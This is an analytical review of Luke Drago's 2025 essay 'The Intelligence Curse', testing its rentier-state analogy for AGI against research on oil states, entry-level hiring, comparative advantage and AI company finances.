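# Luke Drago's January 2025 essay "The Intelligence Curse"

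## What the essay argues

*The Intelligence Curse*, which Luke Drago posted to Substack and the online forum LessWrong in early January 2025, argues that governments and companies could lose their motive to educate, employ or support ordinary people once artificial intelligence can do people's work. If they earned their money from AI, they would gain nothing by doing these things, and so they would stop. Drago named this the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the tendency of many oil- and mineral-rich countries to leave their citizens worse off than their wealth would suggest.

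According to his profile at MATS, an AI safety research training programme, Drago studied history and politics at Oxford and led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. He also co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs and now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

### How it came about

Some months after publishing the essay, Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that it grew out of several conversations with Rudolf Laine, who worked in the same office building. OpenAI had just announced its o3 model, in December 2024, and the two now thought AI able to do most human work might be five years away or less, rather than twenty or fifty. Drago had noticed that the economics of such AI resembled those of an oil state. Laine had separately drafted a piece about what happens to people's power and ambitions when money can buy a substitute for labour.

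Laine published first, on 28 December, under his pen name, L Rudolf L. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argued that AI able to replace labour makes people matter less to production and makes other inputs, such as data centres and factories, matter more. Drago quotes the summary near the top of his own essay: this shift "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans" and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

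Drago aimed to name the phenomenon and build "the evidentiary case for it". He left solutions for a later post but briefly sketched two kinds: people might vote their way out, or new technology might keep them economically useful. That April, Drago and Laine (2025) replaced the essay with a longer series, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*.

### Terms and assumptions

Drago defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", wording taken almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter. The definition covers performance at paid work but not cost. He uses "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and bureaucracies large enough to shape how everyone else lives.

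The comparison with oil relies on three more terms. In economics, rent is income from controlling a scarce asset beyond what it takes to keep that asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and sells for $70, roughly $50 of the price is rent. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rent and little from taxing its citizens' work. The resource curse is the claim that resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and govern worse than comparable countries. Drago uses the term mainly to discuss living standards and focuses on one of several causes, the weak incentive that governments with oil money have to make their people productive.

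Drago states two assumptions. The first is that AGI is achievable and more than 90% likely to exist within 1 to 20 years, though he adds that even ten feels "way too long". The second is that the curse should set in once there is widely available AI that is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity. He expects the outcome to lock in 1 to 5 years later.

These two periods start at different events. A system could outperform people at most work but still cost more than they do, or remain inside the company that built it. AGI would then exist, but the curse would not yet have begun. Drago does not estimate how long this gap might last or derive the figure of 1 to 5 years. To support the 90% figure, he links to other people's writing and notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all made AGI their stated goal, which shows what they intend to build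 but not when they might succeed.

The argument also depends on a third assumption, which Drago states in a footnote and which is as necessary as the other two. He assumes that developers will achieve intent alignment (getting an AI system to do what its operator wants) before value alignment (getting it to act on good values even when its operator wants something else). He adds that they may abandon value alignment altogether, because powerful actors would prefer AI that doesn't refuse them. The argument would fail if AI systems refused to help impoverish people. It would also fail if they obeyed nobody, though that outcome would be bad too.

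### The chain of argument

Drago starts from the premise that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". He argues that they care because people bring them a return, through taxes or profits, and because people affect who stays in power, either by voting or by posing a credible threat to a regime.

Most of the essay concerns the return that states and companies get from investing in people. A state that wants more revenue can raise tax rates, but it can only tax what people produce, so eventually it has to help them produce more. It therefore supports schools and universities, roads, reliable courts, free speech, competitive markets and a safety net for those who take risks. The same spending lifts people out of poverty and gives them influence over the state, because productive citizens have bargaining power and courts let them petition without fear of prison.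 Companies also invest in people when skilled staff are scarce. Drago's example is Silicon Valley, where firms offered large salaries, pool tables, free meals and laundry to programmers they needed to keep.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that self-interest alone can make a ruler provide for his subjects. He compared an autocrat to a bandit who settles down and replaces plunder with regular taxes. This ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory because he collects a share of whatever his subjects earn, so he gains when they earn more. If he takes a third of any added income, he will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by only three dollars, of which he collects one. McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized this idea in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In these terms, Drago asks what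 a ruler does when his subjects no longer earn anything for him to share.

There is good evidence that governments earn a financial return on investing in people today. The OECD's *Public returns from education* puts the average net gain to the public purse, after costs, at about $127,000 for a man who completes tertiary education and $60,600 for a woman. For upper secondary schooling, the figures are $44,600 and $13,700. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* compares many kinds of public programme in the United States and finds the highest value for money in direct investments in the health and education of low-income children. Many of those policies repaid their cost to the government. These findings establish that governments have a financial reason to build schools, though they don't prove that governments build them for that reason. Drago's premise is that AGI would remove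 this financial reason.

Drago argues that AGI would end this arrangement. Earlier technologies left it in place because people had to operate them. A laptop, for example, made an office worker more productive but could not take over the job. AGI could, and a company that kept slower and more expensive human staff would lose to one that did not, so even employers who were fond of their staff would end up replacing them. Companies would then earn their money from AI systems, and states would earn theirs by taxing those companies, much as an oil state relies on oil revenue.

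Once investing in people brings no return, Drago argues, the investment stops. He considers the objection that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because customers will insist on a human. He grants that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but answers that their preference does not matter if nobody with money has an incentive to fund the school. He also expects competition between states to defeat a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The money would come largely from taxes on AI developers, so a state that levied them could see its AI fall behind its rivals'. This step is very important to the argument about rich democracies, where such a payment would be the natural response to mass unemployment, but Drago gives it two sentences. He does not say how large the tax would have to be, or how far behind a state would fall by levying it.

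Finally, Drago argues that people without wages have no economic power, so they cannot make the demands that once won them schools and salaries. The feedback loop that once raised their productivity and living standards together now lowers both.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper from the same month, makes a similar argument. It argues that if AI comes to produce much of a country's output and tax revenue, the state will rely less on nurturing its citizens' abilities, and it also cites rentier states as the existing example. Its conclusion is more cautious than Drago's. He argues that the state's incentive to nurture those abilities disappears, while the paper says societies "might begin to lose" one of the main drivers of civic participation and democracy.

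### The predicted end state

"The Intelligence Curse" describes a grim outcome in which companies dismiss their staff and never hire replacements. Businesses that sell to the public soon decline, and café chains close, because their customers have no income. Manual work lasts a little longer, until robots improve enough to do it. Land, energy, computing power and factories keep their value, so landlords and energy companies do better than ever.

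Drago asks who all this production is for if most people can buy nothing, and answers that it is for the powerful actors themselves. States want territory, and companies want to enrich their owners. A very rich person might want to colonise Mars, or just to live as pleasantly as possible. All of them will want to secure their position, which could take enormous resources on its own.

Someone who starts with nothing today can rise by selling talent or labour, but neither would fetch a price in this economy, so newcomers would have no way up. Those on top would be the people who already had power or were well placed when the curse began. Drago borrows a comparison with feudalism from Laine's essay, which imagines a permanent aristocracy fixed by how much capital each family held when AI replaced labour. He expects the arrangement to last because he sees nothing that would displace AGI, whereas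 the spread of renewable energy now gives oil states some reason to diversify. He summarises the outcome as "a few extraordinarily wealthy players, mass poverty for the rest", and stresses that this is what happens without intervention.

The two essays disagree about poverty. Laine thought that sufficiently strong AI could make material comfort affordable for everyone, and that governments might well pay a basic income out of the proceeds. His best case was a richer, more unequal and static Norway, and he was most troubled that nobody in it could move up or change anything. Drago's darker forecast needs the extra premise that the owners of AI, having no economic reason to support other people, won't do so for any other reason, even when they could easily afford it.

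### The argument as an inequality

The core of the reasoning fits in one line. What follows is an illustration: neither the inequality nor its figures come from Drago. A self-interested state pays for a child's schooling if

t·g + s > c

where t is the tax rate, g is the rise in lifetime earnings that schooling brings, s is the value to rulers of having contented citizens, and c is the cost of the schooling. The first term, t·g, stands for Drago's first reason to invest in people, the return. The second, s, stands for their effect on who holds power.

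Suppose the tax rate is 30%, and schooling costs $100,000 and adds $400,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. Then t·g is $120,000, and the state comes out $20,000 ahead even if s is zero, meaning its rulers place no value on the pupil growing up contented. If AI does every job the pupil could have trained for, g falls to zero. Only s remains on the left-hand side, so the state pays for schooling only if a contented citizen is worth more than $100,000 to its rulers.

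The switch can come well before g reaches zero. With s at zero, the state in this example breaks even when g is about $333,000, so a one-sixth fall in the earnings gain is enough to end the financial case for the school. In practice, the timing depends on the margin, which the OECD figures suggest varies a lot. A net public gain of $13,700 on a woman's upper secondary schooling leaves far less room for earnings to fall than a gain of $127,000 on a man's degree.

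Once g is zero, everything depends on s, and Drago says much less about s than about the return. He accepts that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", but adds that governments are not ready. He does not explain why the votes of people who have lost their wages would stop having an effect. Rich democracies already pay pensions and medical bills for millions of retired people whose future earnings are close to zero, which suggests that s can be large where the beneficiaries vote. Drago could fairly reply that today's workers fund those pensions and expect to receive their own when they retire.

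Olson's theory gives a further reason to doubt that voters would give in without resistance. He argued that a democratic majority takes less for itself through taxes than an autocrat would, because its members also earn incomes in the market and heavy taxes shrink those incomes. A majority with no market income would lose that reason for restraint, so it would have a strong motive to tax AI companies heavily and share out the money for as long as its votes still counted.

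It is harder to say whether they would still count. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the security apparatus and the legal system, along with tax revenue, as areas where states now depend on their citizens. Drago says little about the first two. A government that needs few human soldiers, police officers or officials has less to fear from discontent, so s would shrink along with g, and could even turn negative if rulers came to see educated citizens only as a threat. Oil states offer a partial test, because their rulers already collect most of their revenue without taxing wages, and some, including Oman's, have expanded public services anyway.

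## Evidence from resource-rich states

No country yet runs on AI in place of workers, so Drago looks for evidence in rentier states, whose governments get part of their income from resources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. He writes that these states have "no incentive" to invest in their people and spend only what it takes to get the oil out of the ground and to a port. A few build large safety nets, but "in most cases", he writes, they leave everyone in abject poverty except the small group that controls the rents.

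### The Democratic Republic of Congo

Drago's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion. He quotes a World Bank estimate that 73.5% of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. About one in six people in extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa lives there.

Congo shows that a country can have both mineral wealth and mass poverty, but it is weak evidence for Drago's explanation. A government cannot fund itself from untapped minerals. In the passage Drago quotes, the World Bank blames a long history of conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. War would keep a country poor even if its rulers stood to gain from building schools. Minerals may have helped fund the wars, but Drago describes a different route to poverty.

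In *The Intelligence Curse*, the April 2025 series, Drago and Laine put mining at about a third of Congo's state revenue and oil at about 30% of Norway's. Congo's government therefore gets most of its money from other sources and, on Drago's reasoning, should have kept much of its motive to make people productive. Norway depends on resources almost as heavily by this measure, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world. Drago nevertheless proposes revenue shares as a warning sign, writing that the intelligence curse will have taken hold once state revenues look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo than like the OECD average. A country could meet that test and, like Norway, still be a very good place to live.

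### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Drago takes a better comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog (*From Rents to Welfare*, 2023). Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. They earned similar resource rents per head, but their people fared very differently.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per head, 1995–2014 | slightly above $8,000 | slightly above $8,000 |
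| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Oman's public services grew quickly under Sultan Qaboos. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small entourage kept the oil money, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

The mortality levels for Oman and Equatorial Guinea may not be directly comparable, because Eibl and Hertog label Oman's figure as child mortality and Equatorial Guinea's as infant mortality, which normally covers only the first year of life. The rent data also cover 1995 to 2014, while the mortality figures start in 1971. Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the mid-1990s, so Obiang had little oil money to share or keep for most of the years the mortality figures cover. The 2010 figure counts most against him. After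 some fifteen years of oil wealth, his country still had higher infant mortality than the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where most governments had far less to spend.

### Why some oil rulers spend on their people

Eibl and Hertog argue that fear explains why some rulers with oil money share it and others don't. A ruler who faces an organised mass movement that aims to take over the central government will try to win its supporters away with schools and clinics. Rulers without oil may feel the same fear, but they have to choose between paying for soldiers and paying for teachers, while rulers with oil can pay for both.

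The idea came from Oman, where Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to follow the rulers' decisions. Until 1970 the country looked much as Drago would predict. Oil had brought in new money, but Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He feared that schooling would make his subjects rebellious, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated Indians.

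A leftist insurgency had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to free the whole country. In 1970 a second group began attacking cities on the mainland. Said's son Qaboos deposed him that July with British backing and started building schools within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Military spending also kept growing.

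A single country with British advisers and a palace coup can't establish a general rule, so Eibl and Hertog also ran a global test with data from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 of oil rents per head, and recorded when each country first faced a movement that substantially threatened its regime. They used trends in unthreatened countries to estimate how health and education would have developed in each threatened country without the threat, then compared this estimate with what happened in the 15 years after the threat emerged.

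Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich countries whose rulers faced a movement seeking central power ended up with more equal access to health care and education. Secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, though the results for primary schools were mixed. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor countries, or where rebels wanted to secede. A second statistical method gave broadly the same results.

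These findings have limits that matter for Drago's analogy. The effect held for leftist movements, which tend to demand redistribution, but not for the small mixed group of religious and far-right ones. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil rents with mineral rents or foreign aid, though both bring in much less money than oil. Bad public services can also cause rebellions, so threats do not arise at random. Eibl and Hertog partly address this by checking that threatened countries had followed the same trends as their estimated counterparts before the threats arose.

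In terms of the previous section's inequality, the ruler of an oil state gets little from t·g, the tax on what schooling adds to earnings. The decision therefore depends on s, the value of keeping people contented, which rises when the ruler faces a serious threat.

### Whether poverty is the usual result

Drago quotes Eibl and Hertog to explain why most rentier states end in poverty. In the quoted passage, they expect oil-rich regimes, "all else being equal", to form narrow kleptocratic coalitions that provide little welfare. In the next sentence, which Drago does not quote, they explain that this changes when rulers face a serious threat that they think welfare can defuse. Drago accepts this exception elsewhere, writing that autocrats have no reason to care about people who don't credibly threaten their power.

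The passage describes what Eibl and Hertog expected from earlier theory before they ran their tests. They did not count how many rentier states are poor, and they state that their design cannot show whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less welfare than rulers without oil. Their work supports Drago's account of the incentive but not his phrase "in most cases". He links three other works in a footnote to that claim, but in the April series he and Laine changed the wording to "in many cases", which is easier to defend. In a later chapter they add that an incentive does not make an outcome certain, because cultures and institutions have their own inertia.

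Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) take the stronger claim further in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They propose a tax on the use of AI models and use the same comparison with rentier states to explain why governments might stop caring about citizens. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". For Oman, this is very hard to reconcile with Drago's essay, which reports 9 child deaths per 1,000 births there, well below the Middle East average. Irwin and colleagues also name Norway as a rentier state, though most Norwegians are not destitute.

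Researchers who study the Gulf monarchies now focus on how these states can keep paying for the benefits they already provide. For *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), researchers surveyed Qatari citizens, asking them to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, to find out which benefits they valued most. These states provide generously for their citizens, but that doesn't mean everyone living there is well off. In Qatar, migrant workers are the large majority of the population.

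### Whether a state with AGI could follow Oman

In the January essay, Drago says only that Oman's model "won't be a solution", although a government with AI revenue would also have plenty of money to buy people off. He and Laine give three reasons in the April series. First, Oman has not escaped the resource curse, because its rulers still have the underlying incentive to neglect people. Second, a regime that gives in to a threat can go back to repression later. Third, AI would let rulers spot nearly every threat in advance and defeat armed uprisings with cheap autonomous drones.

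Eibl and Hertog's evidence counts against the worry about a return to repression. Leftist movements had almost disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous services half a century later. Welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents a shared grievance.

The point about surveillance and drones is much stronger. If Oman's rulers built schools because they feared a revolution, rulers without that fear would not have that reason to build them. Existing programmes may also last only because rulers fear the reaction to cuts, in which case surveillance and drones would put those programmes at risk too. Read this way, Eibl and Hertog's findings make Drago's argument more worrying for autocracies, but the argument then depends on how AI changes the balance of force, which the January essay barely discusses.

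### Growth, democracy and welfare

Researchers use "resource curse" for several different effects, and the evidence for them varies. The economist Paul Krugman traces the term to Richard Auty in 1993 and calls the general proposition "familiar though controversial", while Drago presents it as settled.

Economists have mostly studied growth. Sachs and Warner's 1995 article, which reported that resource-rich countries grew more slowly, prompted many further studies, which have never reached agreement. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the papers in this field find a negative effect, 40% find none and 20% find a positive one. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, Havranek and colleagues concluded that overall support for the resource curse was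 weak. *The Paradox of Plenty*, a larger meta-analysis of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, finds the curse only in developing countries, where it is mild. It attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in how they account for natural resources.

Some people have recently argued that the oil and gas boom is hurting the United States by crowding out manufacturing. Frankel (2026) replies in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this claim.

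The evidence on growth doesn't bear very directly on Drago's mechanism. A mining boom can slow growth by drawing workers away from factories or by exposing the economy to large swings in commodity prices, even if the government cares a great deal about its people. But the weak evidence on growth undercuts his flat statement that resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than their peers.

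The evidence on democracy is more favourable to Drago. Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün (2014), in *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse*, treat the link between resource dependence and authoritarian rule as well established. They ask why some countries escape it and look to economic norms for an explanation. Other political scientists doubt that the link is global and attribute it to historical events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa.

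Guyana is a recent test case. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and this country of about 800,000 people is on course to become the world's largest oil producer per head. Its democracy has weakened over the same period. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, note that the party then in power delayed required elections and refused to hand over power between 2018 and 2020, before oil production had fully begun. They see Guyana more as a case of ordinary politics with resources added than as a country cursed by oil. The government was not yet living on oil rents, so Drago's mechanism can't explain what it did. Oil may still have contributed, because politicians who knew the money was coming had more reason to hold on to office.

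Welfare is the outcome closest to Drago's subject, and the findings on it depend on which countries oil states are compared with. Eibl and Hertog report that most cross-country studies link resource rents to worse outcomes, including lower spending on health and education and higher child mortality. Most of these studies compare oil states with other countries at the same income per head, which Eibl and Hertog think makes oil states look worse than they are. Suppose oil raises a country's income per head from $5,000 to $10,000 and its schools improve a little. Its schools will look bad next to those in countries that reached $10,000 without oil, even though they are better than before. The few studies that try to avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

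Compared with other countries at the same income, oil states often do less for their people than they could afford to. But people in these states may not, on average, be worse off than they were before the oil. Drago's incentive argument requires only that governments do less than they could afford to, while his forecast of mass poverty requires people to become worse off in absolute terms, which the welfare research supports much less.

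### Whether good institutions came first

One commenter on the January essay's LessWrong page pointed out that many of the failed rentier states were already poor or badly organised when they found their resource. The commenter argued that it is easier to keep people poor than to take away incomes they already have, and easier never to build a school than to stop a generation from attending one. Rich democracies would therefore be much harder to ruin than Equatorial Guinea was.

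Norway's history fits this well. In the April series, Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden as saying that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, mostly honest bureaucracy by the time it found oil. It used these institutions to bring the money under political control. Listhaug's *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (2005) describes how the state took a strong role in production and set taxes that guaranteed it a large share of the income. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money, now holds over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. These results call for some caution, since International IDEA's *Tackling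 the Resource Curse* warns that many studies of democracy and resources have problems of theory and method.

Drago and Laine accept that good government let Norway break the resource curse. They reply that few countries can copy Norway, because few are as democratic and free of corruption, and freedom has been declining around the world for 19 years in a row. This is a fair warning for most of the world, but it applies much less to the rich democracies, which already have many of the institutions that protected Norway.

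A better reply is that Norway never faced the situation Drago describes. People kept their jobs when the oil arrived, and most state revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians had wages, unions and the power to strike while they decided what to do with the oil money, whereas workers replaced by AI would have only their votes.

The same difference weakens the commenter's point about taking things away. A government that closes a school makes an unpopular decision, and people know whom to blame. Wages could disappear without any such decision, as one employer after another stopped hiring. People who had lost their incomes would then have to persuade the government to create an expensive new programme, which is harder than defending an existing one. The commenter's argument works best for schools, pensions and health care, which rich countries already have and voters expect.

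### The exchange over Karl, Cooper and Centeno

A commenter on the April series rejected the standard account of the resource curse. The commenter argued that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a useful comparison, and that the standard account does not prove that good institutions alone saved Norway. Drago replied by quoting three scholars who explain the curse through the incentives that different kinds of revenue create.

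Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that the way a state raises money shapes how it develops, so the governments of countries that depend on the same export develop similar strengths and weaknesses. Frederick Cooper wrote in 2002 that oil needs few workers, many of them foreign, and that whoever controls its flow collects the rent. In 1997 Miguel Centeno compared Latin America with Europe, where rulers who needed money for wars had to build administrations that could tax their people. Peru could instead sell guano, a fertiliser made from bird droppings, and Chile could sell nitrates. By 1900 nitrates and iodine supplied half of Chile's state revenue, and the government had grown without having to reach far into society or confront the country's inequality.

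Scholars had described Drago's mechanism decades before his essay, in detailed histories of rulers who found easy sources of money and never learned to tax. Centeno's cases are especially useful because they concern what rulers failed to build, which is close to what Drago fears.

These passages do not answer the commenter, though, because none of them shows how often easy revenue leads to poverty or separates its effect from other differences between countries. Drago added that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, but citations measure influence, not whether the argument is correct. Eibl and Hertog place Karl among the writers who expect oil states to pacify their people with generous welfare, so her work can support the claim that oil weakens governments without supporting the claim that it impoverishes citizens. Chile has since become a standard example of a country that manages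 its resources well.

The passage from Karl also helps the other side, because it makes an exception for countries that had already done significant state building before the export arrived. She expects other countries with the same export to end up with similar states. The January commenter had made nearly the same point about Norway and the failed rentier states, and the exception applies to every rich democracy that might soon depend on income from AI.

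## Reasoning and early data on companies and governments

Drago's argument from oil states depends on AGI putting governments and companies in a similar position. He thinks it would, and he lists four ways in which AGI resembles coal or oil. Only immensely wealthy actors can discover and harness it. A few players will control it, mainly the labs that build it and the states where they are based. States and companies that live on its rents won't need people for revenue. Finally, AGI would replace human beings as the "fuel of civilization", as coal replaced wood.

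Most of the argument depends on the claim about revenue. Jet engines are also very expensive to develop, and only a handful of companies make them, but the revenue from jet engines has not ended any government's need for taxpayers.

### The analyst and the laptop

Companies that bought laptops kept hiring analysts, because a laptop couldn't take a task in plain English and do the work. To show how AGI would differ, Drago asks the reader to imagine running a large company in 2030 that hires thousands of junior analysts a year, partly to collect data and write reports, and partly so that some can become senior staff. A lab releases an AI agent that works 20% faster and 10% better than any of them. Using it to do one analyst's work costs $10,000 a year, which Drago calls a saving of at least 80%, implying that an analyst costs at least $50,000. The agent is also predictable, so the company can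 skip interviews, just as drivers don't interview petrol stations before filling up.

The agent's advantage in this example comes mostly from its low price. If speed and quality both add to the value of the output, the agent produces 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as much value as the analyst. It would be the better buy at any price below $66,000, and at $10,000 the company gets 6.6 times as much value per dollar. Even an agent somewhat worse than a person would be the better buy at $10,000, as long as the company could tolerate its mistakes.

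Checking for those mistakes costs money, though. One reader of Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a study of AI prices for the research group Epoch AI, replied that finished work also requires retries and human approval. If each agent took up half an analyst's time, the cost would rise to $35,000, the saving would shrink to 30%, and the company would still need half its analysts. Companies are in roughly this position now. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the organisation's standard for an employee on its own work tasks.

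A company that stops hiring juniors will also run out of people to promote. Drago expects AI to overtake the chief executive within months or years of overtaking the analysts, in which case the shortage wouldn't matter. If the gap were twenty years, companies would still need senior staff, and nobody would have trained them. The prospect of that shortage might not save the junior jobs, because each company would rather poach trained staff than pay to train its own.

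### Entry-level hiring so far

Drago wrote in January 2025 that AI was already starting to "shrink analyst classes" and trigger layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provided better evidence later that year, using US payroll records to follow workers in jobs that AI could affect. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. This matches the thought experiment's prediction that companies will keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

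For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Both findings could be right, since a company can hire fewer graduates without changing anyone's pay or hours. The American decline began as interest rates rose and the pandemic boom in technology hiring ended. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove these influences by accounting for shocks to individual companies, but they could not run an experiment. Neither study covers the much stronger models of 2026. Together, the studies give Drago some support on junior hiring but none for a general collapse in demand for workers.

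A stable labour market would not prove Drago wrong either. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while AI automates part of the economy's work, then collapse shortly before it automates the rest. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop paying for skills they expect AI to make worthless. Junior hiring could therefore fall before AI can do junior workers' jobs.

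### Comparative advantage

A standard economic argument that displaced workers will find other work rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Drago wrote a 1,500-word reply to this objection but cut it from the essay for length.

Suppose an AI system can produce 100 market analyses or 20 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The system's owner gives up five analyses for each lesson plan the system writes, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person writes the lesson plans and the owner trades between one and five analyses for each. But if competition has pushed the price of an analysis down to ten cents, the person's job pays at most fifty cents an hour. If managing the person costs more than that, the owner won't offer the job.

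Whether people could live on such wages depends largely on how scarce computing power is. The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks and pay people well to do the others. Pascual Restrepo is less optimistic in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, as computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

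On either account, the cost of using AI for a job limits what a person can earn by doing it. That limit could fall quickly. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, Drago's $10,000 agent would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. However, they measured performance by test scores, and they found that the decline slows the longer a level of performance has been available. Computing power is also scarce now, which supports Smith's argument. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the AI company Anthropic paid significantly more for computing power under short contracts than under long-term ones.

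Low wages would matter less if everything people needed also became cheap, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. A worker might then afford any amount of software and entertainment but not a home. Comparative advantage is a good reason to doubt that human work would disappear entirely, but a much weaker reason to expect it to pay a living wage.

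### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, workers should receive a smaller share of national income. In the United States, the share of gross domestic income going to employee pay and benefits has fallen from a peak around 1970 to about half, but this decline began decades before today's AI existed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* puts labour's share of US output at around 60% and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. Only the higher of the two figures includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, so the ten-point gap between them does not show that labour's share fell.

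The lower labour share is not enough by itself to show an intelligence curse. Workers' share can fall while their pay rises. If national income grows from 100 to 110 and pay grows from 50 to 54, workers earn 8% more, but their share falls from 50% to 49%. Profits can also outgrow wages for reasons other than AI, such as weaker competition between companies. Most importantly, the labour share doesn't measure whether governments or employers have become less willing to invest in people, which is what Drago predicts.

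### Whether AI labs can live on rent

As money stops going to workers, Drago expects AI labs to become "the new rentiers", charging every company that wants to replace its staff. Start-ups that build products on the labs' models would prosper only briefly, until the models could do everything themselves. The labs would account for a significant share of world output. Other companies would trade with them and with each other, and governments would tax them all.

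A commenter on LessWrong objected that AI labs can't operate like oil states, because oil stays in the ground and roughly keeps its value, while a lab always has rivals trying to build something stronger or cheaper. In the commenter's view, a lab has to spend everything it earns on keeping up, or it will fall behind for good.

Price data support the commenter. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye found that in under 18 months the cost fell to 0.04 cents. Across five benchmarks, prices fell by 66% a quarter just after AI first reached a given level, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that prices may fall faster at first because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. Such a premium is a rent, but it shrinks within months, whereas an oil field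 can produce rents for decades.

The exact rate at which prices have fallen is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers suggested that prices have fallen partly because investors are covering the companies' losses.

Those losses are large. OpenAI's revenue has stalled at about $50 billion a year, and the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to press reports that Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Anthropic is in better shape. Nolan reports that its third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blames the loss mainly on expensive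 short-term computing power, but also cites $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Its adjusted profit margin, which leaves out those charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue compared with the previous quarter.

The labs also have little room to raise prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that four companies were almost level in a public ranking of models in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best free models that run on a home computer trail the leading models by a year or less. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that free models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading labs' own models are getting cheaper as well as better. That helps the labs compete with free models but not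 with each other.

The labs already resemble oil companies in that they earn a lot of money with few people. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. But much of that money goes to suppliers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion in revenue on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter. Any lasting rent may be going to the owners of chips, power stations and land, whom Drago also expects to do well.

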